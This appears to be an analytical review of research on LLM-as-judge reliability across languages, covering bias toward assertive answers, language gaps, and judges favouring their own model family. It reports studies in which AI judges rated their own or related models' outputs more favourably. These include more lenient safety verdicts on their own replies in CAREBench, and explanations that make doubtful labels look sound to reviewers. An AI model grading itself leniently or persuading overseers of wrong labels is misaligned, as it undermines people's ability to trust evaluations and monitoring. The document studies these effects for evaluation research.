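The result was very different when the judge saw two correct answers side by side. It chose the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons and never chose the hedged one, although it could declare a tie. The assertive answer won every time in English, Hinglish and Bengali, and 98.75% of the time in Hindi. But a wrong assertive answer beat a correct hedged one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

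Datta and Baitalik tested one judge on short factual questions, where a plain statement looks more like the reference answer, and they don't claim a general bias against hedging. Such a uniform preference for plain statements would not favour one language by itself, but it could create a gap between languages if a chatbot hedged more in one than in another and the judge compared its answers with those of a less cautious rival.

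The study is relevant to Anthropic's labels for candor and caution, since people often express humility and care by hedging. But the judge assessed correctness, so the results don't show how well a model recognizes humility in Hindi. The fault in the pilot is a more useful lesson, because a clumsy translation of "I think" could make a judge miss the humility in the Hindi version of a conversation. A check based on translations would then record a language bias that doesn't occur in natural Hindi.

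### Why single scores and side-by-side choices disagree

A judge can give high scores to answers in lower-resource languages and still judge them inaccurately. But high scores for answers judged one at a time do conflict with the choices judges make between an English answer and one in another language. If a judge simply added a bonus to every Hindi answer, Hindi answers should beat English ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that English usually won, at least when the question was in English.

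The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | *Fairness or Fluency?* | Yin's translation test | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Forced choice between two languages | Choice between two languages, ties allowed | One answer alone |
| Answers | One right and one wrong exam answer | The same good answer twice | The weaker answer from each pair |
| Languages | English against 14 others | English against Chinese | 23 languages |
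| Result | English usually preferred with English questions | Mostly ties, the rest leaning towards Chinese | English at or near the bottom |

The choice of judges can't be the whole explanation, because Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B were judges in both of the larger studies. Aya's average score across Zhou and colleagues' four categories was lower for English than for any of the other 22 languages, but Aya preferred English in mixed pairs. M-Prometheus scored English fourth highest, but in mixed pairs it almost always preferred the other language when the question was in that language. The scores a judge gives to single answers are evidently a poor guide to which answer it will choose in a mixed pair.

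Side-by-side comparisons do not always favour English. GPT-4.1 Mini leaned towards Chinese in Yin's test and also gave English answers low scores when rating them one at a time, so its two sets of results agree.

Researchers have directly tested whether judges behave differently when they compare two answers than when they score each one alone, but mostly in English. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the lower-ranked answer in a more assertive style. Judges switched to it in 35.5% of cases when comparing the two answers, but in only 9.0% when scoring each one alone. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found that comparing answers strengthens judges' preferences for superficial features such as length and an authoritative tone.

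Part of that difference may come from how much detail each format can record. In a separate test by Tripathi and colleagues, judges gave equally good answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared ties in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A slight preference may not change a whole-number score or a yes-or-no label, but it can decide a close comparison. This could explain why a preference for English is stronger when answers are compared in pairs, but not why Aya's preference changes direction.

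The quality of the answers could explain a change of direction, because judges tend to give scores closer to the middle of the scale in lower-resource languages. One of Son and colleagues' judges gave a coherent reading exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback was that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave an incoherent exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

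Suppose a judge marks good Hindi answers down by 0.8 points and weak ones up by 0.5, while scoring English correctly. A test that uses only weak answers, like Zhou and colleagues', will find that Hindi scores higher. In mixed pairs, a correct English answer beats a wrong Hindi one by 0.5 points less than it should, while a correct Hindi answer beats a wrong English one by 0.8 points less. English therefore has an advantage:

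advantage for English = penalty on good Hindi answers − bonus on weak Hindi answers = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

The same judge can thus look biased towards Hindi in one study and towards English in the other. But no study has measured the penalty and the bonus and then checked whether they predict the choices in mixed pairs. The explanation also fits Yin's results poorly. That test used only good answers, so English should have won. Perhaps the judges handle Chinese too well for the penalty to matter.

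The language of the instructions is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues wrote theirs in the language of the answer, while *Fairness or Fluency?* uses an English prompt. In the experiment by Mehrabi and colleagues, translating the instructions moved Aya's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions. The choice could therefore matter a great deal, but nobody has tested it on mixed pairs.

In Anthropic's study, Claude labelled one conversation at a time, so scores that judges give to single answers are a closer guide to its likely errors than their choices between pairs. A judge's preference for English when it compares an English answer with one in another language is not evidence that it would also find more candor or rigor in English conversations.

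To settle the conflict, researchers would need to have one judge score good and weak answers in every language one at a time, then choose between paired answers in different languages, with ties allowed and the same instructions throughout. If English answers scored low individually but still won the paired comparisons, the judging format would explain the conflict. If the individual scores predicted the choices, the existing studies would more likely disagree because they used different answers, languages and prompts.

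## Measuring a judge's preference for its own family

A judge may give high marks to models from its own family because it favours them or because their answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62%, and the judges from the other three families gave them an average win rate of 54%, so part of Qwen's lead came from the quality of its answers. To separate favouritism from quality, researchers need either an independent measure of quality or a comparison in which quality cancels out.

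### Human ratings as the measure of quality

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of paired chatbot answers. They compared how often a judge agrees with people when people prefer its own answer and when they prefer the other one:

bias = agreement when people prefer the judge's answer − agreement when people prefer the other answer

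GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. The margin of error is about 6 points because the second group is small.

However, a gap like this can arise without any bias, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters make mistakes 10% of the time. They will correctly reject GPT-4's answer in 90 pairs and wrongly reject it in another 90. A judge that always picks the better answer will agree with only half of the 180 rejections but with 99% of the votes in GPT-4's favour, so its bias score will be 0.49, almost the same as GPT-4's. An error rate of 10% is realistic, since two such voters would agree 82% of the time, and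 Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement.

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues is a stronger method because it also accounts for how the judge rates other models' answers of the same quality. In their illustration, the judge's rating is 0.8 times the human rating, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

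Nine models each responded to 596 questions or summarization tasks, then rated all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models barely favoured theirs, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

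The bonuses were small, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the self bonus to a difference of about 0.02 in average score, which could still determine whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o ranks higher. They used 90% confidence intervals, so about one of the 13 estimates (nine for self-preference and four for families) would look like a real effect by chance even if no judge were biased. Their standard errors also don't account for all nine judges rating the same answers, which may make the intervals too narrow.

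Errors in the human ratings can also distort this measurement. If Claude's answers are better than the human ratings indicate, a Claude judge that scores them accurately will seem to favour its own family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a check they replaced the human ratings with those of judges from a model family left out of the comparison. The GPT and Claude judges still favoured their own families, so mistakes by human raters are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

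### Other models as the measure of quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, relied mainly on model judges to measure quality. They averaged the choices of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and called the result the gold judgment. None of the three belongs to the main families they tested. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = win rate a judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them

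For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, and by this measure it slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's judgment with Llama's would suggest that Qwen favours itself, because Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%.

The gold judges are an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs, a kappa of about 0.43.

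Chen and colleagues found the largest DBG scores among small models. The version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points, and the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased towards themselves.

But a judge that guesses can also get a high DBG score. Suppose the gold judges give a weak model a win rate of 8% against a strong one. If the weak model picks winners at random, it gives itself about 50%, and its DBG score is about 42 points. The smallest models may therefore be incompetent judges rather than biased ones. For the larger models, chance could account for scores of two or three points, because the margin of error is about four points if a judge and the gold judges disagree on a quarter of the 500 items in each dataset.

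The same flaw could create a false family-by-language interaction. A judge might read English well but have to guess in Yoruba. If its own answers are worse than the other model's in both languages, guessing raises their win rate in Yoruba, so the judge seems to favour itself more in that language. If its answers are better, guessing lowers their win rate, so it seems to favour itself less.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

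Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku against Llama 3.1 70B. When they swapped the order of the answers, Claude changed its choice in more than 45% of cases, and they counted these as ties. Claude preferred its own answer in 96.6% of the remaining cases, while the gold judges preferred Claude's answer 88.0% of the time. They say only that Claude may be biased. A judge probably keeps its choice when there is a clear winner, so the comparison may be uneven.

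### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

Awuni and colleagues largely avoid having to measure quality. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers, so the test measures family preference without self-preference. For each family, they calculate

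lift = win rate from its own family's judge − average win rate from the other three judges

The answers are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so a family's overall quality cancels out.

| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate from own family's judge | Win rate from other judges | Lift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
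| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

The average lift is 6.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4. A more obvious method, comparing the win rate a judge gives its own family with those it gives the others, mostly measures differences in the strength of the families' answers. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so this method gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge −0.4, even though their lifts are equal.

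The lift is somewhat larger than the amount by which one judge favours its own family. When the Gemma judge favours Gemma, the other families win less often, which lowers their "other judges" figures. Compared with the average of all four judges, a judge from the same family adds about five points.

Quality cancels out only if all judges reward the same qualities in an answer. A Gemma judge may favor long explanations, for instance, and Gemma models may write them for the same reason. The lift would then reflect a difference in criteria, and the test can't show which criteria are better. Awuni and colleagues addressed part of this problem with human labels for 248 pairs. Accounting for those labels barely changed the family effect (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds). But the two annotators gave the same label only 66.5% of the time, so small differences in quality could remain unaccounted for.

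The size of the effect is also less certain than the interval suggests. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues count these pairs as ties, which removes the preference for one position but also hides any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points, though these are a selected group in which some judges appear more often than others. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 3.7 points. Across 72 ways of running the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

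### Leniency towards a model's own failures

All of these tests concern answer quality. A judge's bias may differ when it labels behaviour, as in Anthropic's study. The closest evidence on this comes from *CAREBench* by Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026). Its 500 prompts involve risks to children, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for risk, and a score of at least 1.7 counted as "unacceptable".

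Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first compared the failure rates that the three judges gave each model, and saw no strong pattern of favouritism. They then fitted a regression:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = judge's strictness + writer's tendency to fail + same-family term

Like the crossed panel, this tests whether a judge treats its own family differently after allowing for how strict the judge is and how often the writer fails. The same-family term was −0.35, and the published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.46 to −0.24. The odds that a judge would call a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower when the reply came from its own family. If an unrelated judge would fail 30% of a model's replies, a related one would fail about 23%.

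The interval is probably too narrow, because three judges scored each reply and the regression has no term for the individual prompt or reply. The same-family term also seems to measure self-preference rather than a preference for relatives. The regression covers replies from the three judges and from Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, so the only "same-family" verdicts are those in which a model scored its own replies.

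A judge may be lenient for reasons other than recognizing its own writing. A model that considers a certain kind of reply acceptable is more likely both to write it and to approve it. The judges had a scoring guide and four similar replies with human labels, which should have reduced differences in their standards but evidently didn't remove them.

Like other errors in yes-or-no labels, a judge's leniency toward its own family creates a false gap between languages only if it differs between them. For example, unrelated judges might fail 30% of a model's replies in both languages, while a judge from the model's family fails 23% in the language where it is lenient and 30% in the other.

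These results don't carry over directly to warmth, because rating a reply as warm is neither favorable nor unfavorable. A test of acceptability can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 overestimates or underestimates the warmth of Claude's replies.

### Why some studies find little or no preference

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, found hardly any self-preference when models judged short answers to questions about a passage. They counted the cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. Among answers that did not match the correct one word for word, this happened 5.77% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.63% for Qwen 2 7B, and less than 0.3% for the larger Llama and Qwen models. They also report that any preference for answers from models of the same family was weaker than a model's preference for its own answers.

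The main reason is probably that the judge could see the correct answer. If the correct answer is "30 April" and a model writes "12 May", the judge has little room to favour that model. Short answers also have little style for the judge to recognize. Warmth has no correct answer to show the judge, so we can infer little from this reassuring result about studies of values.

The counting rule can also overstate or understate a judge's preference. A judge that accepts almost anything will often be the only one to accept its own wrong answer, so the figure for Llama 3.1 8B may reflect general leniency. But the six other judges included the model's relatives, and if they shared its preference and also accepted the answer, the case did not count. When Ho and colleagues allowed up to two of the six to accept it, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 14.77%.

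In the LessWrong post *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but here too judges only slightly favoured stories by their own character or model family. A judge's character would matter for a comparison of languages only if it came through more strongly in some languages than in others.

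Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama judges, while Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 points, the smallest of their four families. In a repeat with smaller judges, Llama's lift was 3.1 points, with an interval that started at zero. The studies used different versions of Llama, and slight preferences show up more easily in pairwise judging, which Awuni and colleagues used, than in ratings of single answers. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, since a weak preference in Llama judges would fit both results.

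Claude judges have less evidence in their favour. They preferred their own family in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and Opus 4.6 was one of the three judges in *CAREBench*. But none of these studies tested Sonnet 4.6, the judge in Anthropic's study, and results for a family's older models may not apply to its newer ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers, while Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did.

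### Do judges prefer what is familiar?

Nobody tells the judge which model wrote an answer, so something in the text must trigger the preference. In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges overrate text with low perplexity. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, because the model would have chosen similar words.

One study tested six open models, all now obsolete, as judges. For each pair of answers, it measured the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choice with people's. Four of the six favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the less surprising one, more than people did. In those four, this tendency was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

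Wataoka and colleagues could not test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, because they could not obtain its perplexities. Familiarity also doesn't always produce self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, had a slightly negative bias score, although it preferred familiar text and its own writing was more familiar to it than other models' writing.

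Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The DBG score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 with the attractive style, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with the humorous style. These results make it somewhat more plausible that translation weakened any family preference in Anthropic's test with translated conversations.

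Awuni and colleagues measured how familiar answers from different families were to each judge by having it calculate the probability of every token in an answer's first 400 characters, given the text before it. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so tokens in answers from its own family were about twice as predictable to the judge.

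Adding this measure of familiarity to a regression that already accounted for quality, style and length reduced the family effect from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, a drop of 61%. The remaining effect was still distinguishable from zero (p = 0.006). Familiarity is thus closely tied to family preference but does not fully account for it.

Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Good writing may be easier to predict and also more deserving of a high score. In this kind of regression, a coefficient can also change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the effect. A direct test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

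### What familiarity would predict for languages

These studies offer almost no direct evidence on whether family preference changes with language. Awuni et al. and Krishna-Kumar et al. tested only English, and Ho et al. used English datasets. Chen et al. included translation from German, but the judges compared the English translations. Wataoka et al., Spiliopoulou et al. and Garg's summary of his findings don't mention the languages of the texts. Mikhailov et al. did measure family preference in several languages.

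The familiarity account does lead to a prediction, though it is an inference from English results. If familiarity drives part of the preference, then

family preference in a language = k × (familiarity of relatives' text − familiarity of other models' text) + remainder

where k is how much the judge rewards familiarity. What matters is the difference between the two kinds of text. A judge may find all Hindi text more surprising than English, but that alone would not make it favour its relatives more in Hindi.

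The table applies this to Awuni and colleagues' English figures and to two invented languages. It assumes that familiarity causes the 0.183 drop in their regression, and that k and the remainder are the same in every language.

| Language | Log-probability, relatives' text | Log-probability, other models' text | Difference | Predicted family preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (measured) | −0.69 | −1.38 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
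| Language A (invented) | −1.60 | −1.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Language B (invented) | −1.60 | −2.80 | 1.20 | 0.43 |

The judge's perplexity on text from models of its own family is the same in languages A and B, and higher in both than in English. But compared with English, its preference for its own family is weaker in language A and stronger in language B.

Family preference could be weaker or stronger in a lower-resource language than in English. If every developer trains on the same few websites and books, models from different companies may write alike. A judge's own family would then be harder to distinguish from the others, and the preference would be weaker. But if developers fill the gaps with their own translations or synthetic text, each family could acquire distinctive habits in that language, and the preference would be stronger. The familiarity account therefore predicts that family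 preference can vary by language, but not that it is strongest in languages with little data.

Measuring the difference in familiarity would run into the problem that Zhou and colleagues raised with per-token averages. Comparing the total log-probability of answers with the same content and similar length would avoid this problem.

Repeating the crossed panel in each language would test the prediction, but it would need a lot of data. With 194 prompts, the margin of error for one family's lift is nearly three points. The margin for the difference between two languages would be about four points, so the test could easily miss an interaction of two or three points. Anthropic would also have to supply the token probabilities for Claude, since outside researchers often can't obtain them for closed models. It could calculate them for Sonnet 4.6 on replies from Claude and from another company's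 model, in the same 20 languages.

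## Judges compared with human annotators in Indian and other languages

Most measurements of family preference cover only English. Studies that compare judges with human annotators cover more languages, and two of them also report how much a judge favoured its own family. Neither shows that this preference differs between languages. But in the older study, GPT-4 gave Hindi and Odia answers almost the same marks, while native speakers rated the Odia answers far lower.

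### Ninety thousand human judgments

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. The questions were not translations of each other, so the question sets are not parallel text.

Workers from the Indian data company Karya, all native speakers, judged the answers on smartphones, and GPT-4 did the same tasks. In the pairwise task, they picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. In the pointwise task, they rated an answer's language and its usefulness from 0 to 2 each and marked whether it contained invented facts. The maximum total score was 5. Three people judged each item. The table shows the average Fleiss' kappa.

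| Task and questions | Between people | Between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pointwise, all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Pointwise, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pointwise, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The comparison slightly favors GPT-4 because its verdicts were measured against the combined verdict of three people, which is more stable than any one person's.

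In the pairwise task, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators least in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In Hindi and Kannada, it agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on pointwise scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

GPT-4 often missed invented facts and grammatical mistakes. The human annotators searched online to check an answer, while GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. When the annotators found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the annotators.

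### How a ranking survives poor agreement on single answers

Watts and colleagues also turned the pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. They compared GPT-4's ranking of the models with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.76, so the order was the same in both rankings for about 88% of model pairs.

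A ranking can be this good because each model's rating draws on at least 220 comparisons, and random errors largely cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A in 70% of its comparisons, B in 60% and C in 40%, and a judge reverses the human verdict at random 30% of the time. The judge's kappa with the human verdicts is only about 0.4. Its verdicts give win rates of 58%, 54% and 46%, which are closer together but in the right order. With 260 comparisons per model, the margin of error is about six points, so A and B could easily swap places, but C will probably stay last.

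In Marathi, GPT-4 agreed poorly with people on single comparisons, yet it ranked 60 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as they did. Four of the six disagreements involved one model, Google's Gemma 7B. The large differences in quality between the models also made them easier to rank than models of similar quality would be. For example, a judge needs little skill to see that Llama 2 7B was weak, since it was at or near the bottom in every language.

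None of this shows that the judge can compare languages, since a bonus for every Odia answer would leave the Odia ranking unchanged.

### A gap that GPT-4 did not see

The pointwise scores suggest that something like this happened. The table gives the average scores out of 5 for five models in Hindi and Odia.

| Model that wrote the answers | Hindi: people | Hindi: GPT-4 | Odia: people | Odia: GPT-4 |
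|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.95 | 5.00 | 2.55 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.95 | 1.50 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.50 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.85 | 5.00 | 3.30 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.95 | 4.85 | 1.05 | 4.95 |

Human annotators scored GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.5 points lower in Odia than in Hindi, while GPT-4 scored it only 0.2 points lower. GPT-4 gave the language of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Odia answers 1.90 out of 2, and Odia speakers gave it 0.

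Some of the human gap may come from the annotators, because different people scored each language and the Odia workers may have been stricter. Each average also covers only 20 answers, to different questions. But the workers separately reported many grammatical errors in the Odia answers, and strictness alone can't easily explain a score of zero for all 20. GPT-4's scores probably hid a real difference between the languages.

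Family preference can't be the main reason for GPT-4's generous scores, since it scored the Llama models just as generously in Odia. Family preference might still have raised the GPT models' scores somewhat, but these results can't show that, because GPT-4 scored almost everything close to 5 and so had little room to score its own family higher.

### GPT-4's rank under GPT-4

To look for self-preference, Watts and colleagues compared each model's rank in GPT-4's ratings with its rank in the human ratings. GPT-4 ranked 1.4 places higher on average in its own ratings, the largest gain among the 11 models they tested in most of the languages. They read this as evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own output.

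However, Gemma 7B gained almost as much, 1.3 places, and it isn't related to GPT-4. The evidence for a wider preference for GPT models is weaker still. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 0.4 places. The paper reports a gain of 0.6 for GPT-4o, but the average gain across its rankings for the separate languages is only 0.2.

In those rankings, GPT-4's shift also varied by language, from a loss of one place in Gujarati to a gain of five in Telugu. This is weak evidence of a family-by-language interaction, because Gemma 7B's shift varied nearly as much, from no change in six languages to a gain of four places in Bengali, Marathi and Telugu. Ranks are also a crude measure. GPT-4 could not have gained five places in Punjabi, because people already ranked it third there, and when it came first in Telugu under its own judgment, its lead over GPT-4o was well within the margin of error. Without a second judge, there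 is no way to tell whether GPT-4 was favouring itself or applied different standards from the annotators.

### Seven languages and five criteria

Mikhailov and colleagues used twelve judges, which makes their test of family preference much stronger. *PRIMEAPE* contains 2,205 pairs of answers, 1,242 of them in English. For the other six languages, people translated 20 of the 125 English instructions. Five models then answered each instruction, which gives ten pairs per instruction. The answers are not translations of one another, so judges compare different content in each language.

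Fifteen annotators at the data company Toloka compared the pairs. All had native or near-native command of the languages they worked in. For each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality), they chose the better answer or a tie and wrote a short reason. They could reject a pair if, for example, a model had refused to answer or they did not feel confident. They rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish pairs and 97 of the French ones, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba.

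The judges include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Llama and Qwen models, all now superseded. The table shows how well the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the annotators, measured by macro-F1. This score gives the three possible labels equal weight, and a perfect match would be 100.

| Language | Pairs | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
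| English | 1,242 | 44.3 | 38.5 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| French | 103 | 58.9 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Hindi | 200 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| Norwegian | 174 | 53.6 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Spanish | 86 | 49.6 | 42.1 | 52.8 | 49.1 | 47.0 |
| Urdu | 200 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 47.8 |
| Yoruba | 200 | 64.6 | 45.5 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 50.4 |

Agreement was highest in Hindi and lower in English than in most other languages. The average over all twelve judges was 52.0 in Hindi, 44.3 in Urdu, 32.2 in English and 31.4 in Yoruba. The extra English instructions don't explain the low English average, because it barely changed without them.

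A likelier reason is how often the annotators called a tie. The judges called ties much less often than people did, but the Hindi annotators also called few. On naturalness, the French annotators nearly always called a tie, so a judge that never calls one could match at most 4.9% of their labels, compared with up to 97.5% of the Hindi labels. Gemini's score of 12.0 for French naturalness may therefore reflect the annotators' frequent ties more than its ability in French.

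The safety scores have a similar weakness. In Spanish, the annotators saw a difference in safety in only one of the 86 pairs. A judge that called every pair a tie would score 49.7, so Gemini's 49.1 is almost no evidence of whether it can recognize an unsafe answer in Spanish.

Some failures seem to come from how the judge handles a language. Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.2 on safety in Spanish and 38.7 in English, but only 8.5 in Yoruba. The annotators saw no difference in safety in 92.5% of the Yoruba pairs, while Llama almost always named one answer as safer. The small model Phi-4-mini gave a readable verdict in Yoruba only 1.9% of the time, and the researchers counted missing verdicts as errors.

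### Judges that agree with each other and not with people

The five best judges agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. Most often, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

Judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as much as unrelated judges did, with an average kappa of 0.30 against 0.29. A majority vote of the best five judges was slightly less accurate than Gemini alone.

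Reading a judge's explanation doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. In English, Norwegian and Urdu, people read judges' reasons without seeing the instruction or the answers, and said which answer the reasons supported. When the judge and the annotator disagreed, the reasons were read as supporting the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's 2%. This is a concern for Anthropic's 2025 check, in which reviewers saw Claude's reasoning alongside its labels, because a persuasive explanation could make a doubtful label look acceptable.

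### Measuring the excess preference

Mikhailov and colleagues measure a judge's preference for a related model in three steps:

1. They take the pairs that include an answer by the related model and compare how strongly the judge and the annotators prefer that answer. The difference is the judge's excess preference. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers average the results.
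2. They calculate the same excess for six control judges from other families: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4-mini and three Qwen models.
3. They subtract the controls' excess from the judge's.

As a formula, this is

preference = (judge − people) − (control judges − people)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 55% of the time in the six languages other than English, while Claude Sonnet 4 as judge prefers them 65% of the time and the controls prefer them 57.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's rate is then 10 points above the human rate and the controls' rate is 2.4 points above it, a difference of 7.6 points.

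The observed result averages about 7.6 over the five criteria: 3.7 for relevance, 11.8 for naturalness, 7.6 for truthfulness, 9.2 for safety and 5.8 for overall quality. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 10.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In their other analyses, the researchers resampled the instructions within each language, which treats six translations of one instruction as unrelated. If they did the same here, the interval may be slightly too narrow.

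The human labels have little effect on this measure because "People" appears in both brackets. If all the judges give valid verdicts on the same pairs, the term cancels, leaving the related judge's preference minus that of the controls. The measure is therefore much like the one Awuni and colleagues used, which compares judges with each other and needs no human labels. Mistakes by the annotators do little harm, but the labels also can't be used to confirm that the related judge is wrong and the controls are right.

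The result also depends on how good the control judges are. Two of them, Phi-4-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, often failed to give a valid verdict, and Qwen chose whichever answer came first in nearly half of its comparisons. A judge that always chooses the first answer gives every model a 50% win rate when each pair is judged in both orders. Suppose Claude's answers deserve a 65% win rate. If four controls give them 65% and two give them 50%, the controls average 60%, and a fair Claude judge appears to favour its family by five points.

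### Family preference or a taste for long answers?

The table shows the results for all twelve pairings in percentage points. Only two are cases of self-preference in the strict sense, where a model judges its own answers.

| Judge | English answers | Answers in the six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.3 (Claude 3 Opus) | +7.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | +11.0 (GPT-4) | +5.3 (GPT-4o-mini) |
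| GPT-4o-mini | −7.0 (GPT-4) | +10.0 (itself) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 (Llama 3 70B) | −3.2 (itself) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 (Llama 3 70B) | −1.3 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 (Llama 3 70B) | +5.3 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Length could explain several of these figures. GPT-4o-mini favoured the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, compared with an average of 2.8 points for the controls. It also wrote the longest answers in all six of the other languages. In Norwegian, its answers averaged 395 words and Claude's averaged 137. In English, GPT-4o-mini marked down its relative, GPT-4, which had written the shortest answers.

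The same is true of Llama 3.3 70B, which favours long answers and favoured its relative in English, where that model's answers were the longest. GPT-5 favoured long English answers less than people did, and it favoured GPT-4's short ones. A judge's length bias could therefore be mistaken for a preference for its own family, or could hide such a preference.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception. It preferred Claude's answers in both columns, and length can't be the reason, because it too favoured longer answers more than people did and Claude's were among the shortest in every language. This is the most relevant result for a study in which Claude judges Claude, although the judge here is an older model than Sonnet 4.6.

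The preference was largest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). The paper links this to research that found stronger self-preference for subjective criteria, such as tone, than for criteria that are easier to verify. Warmth is also a matter of tone, but labeling a response's warmth is different from judging its quality.

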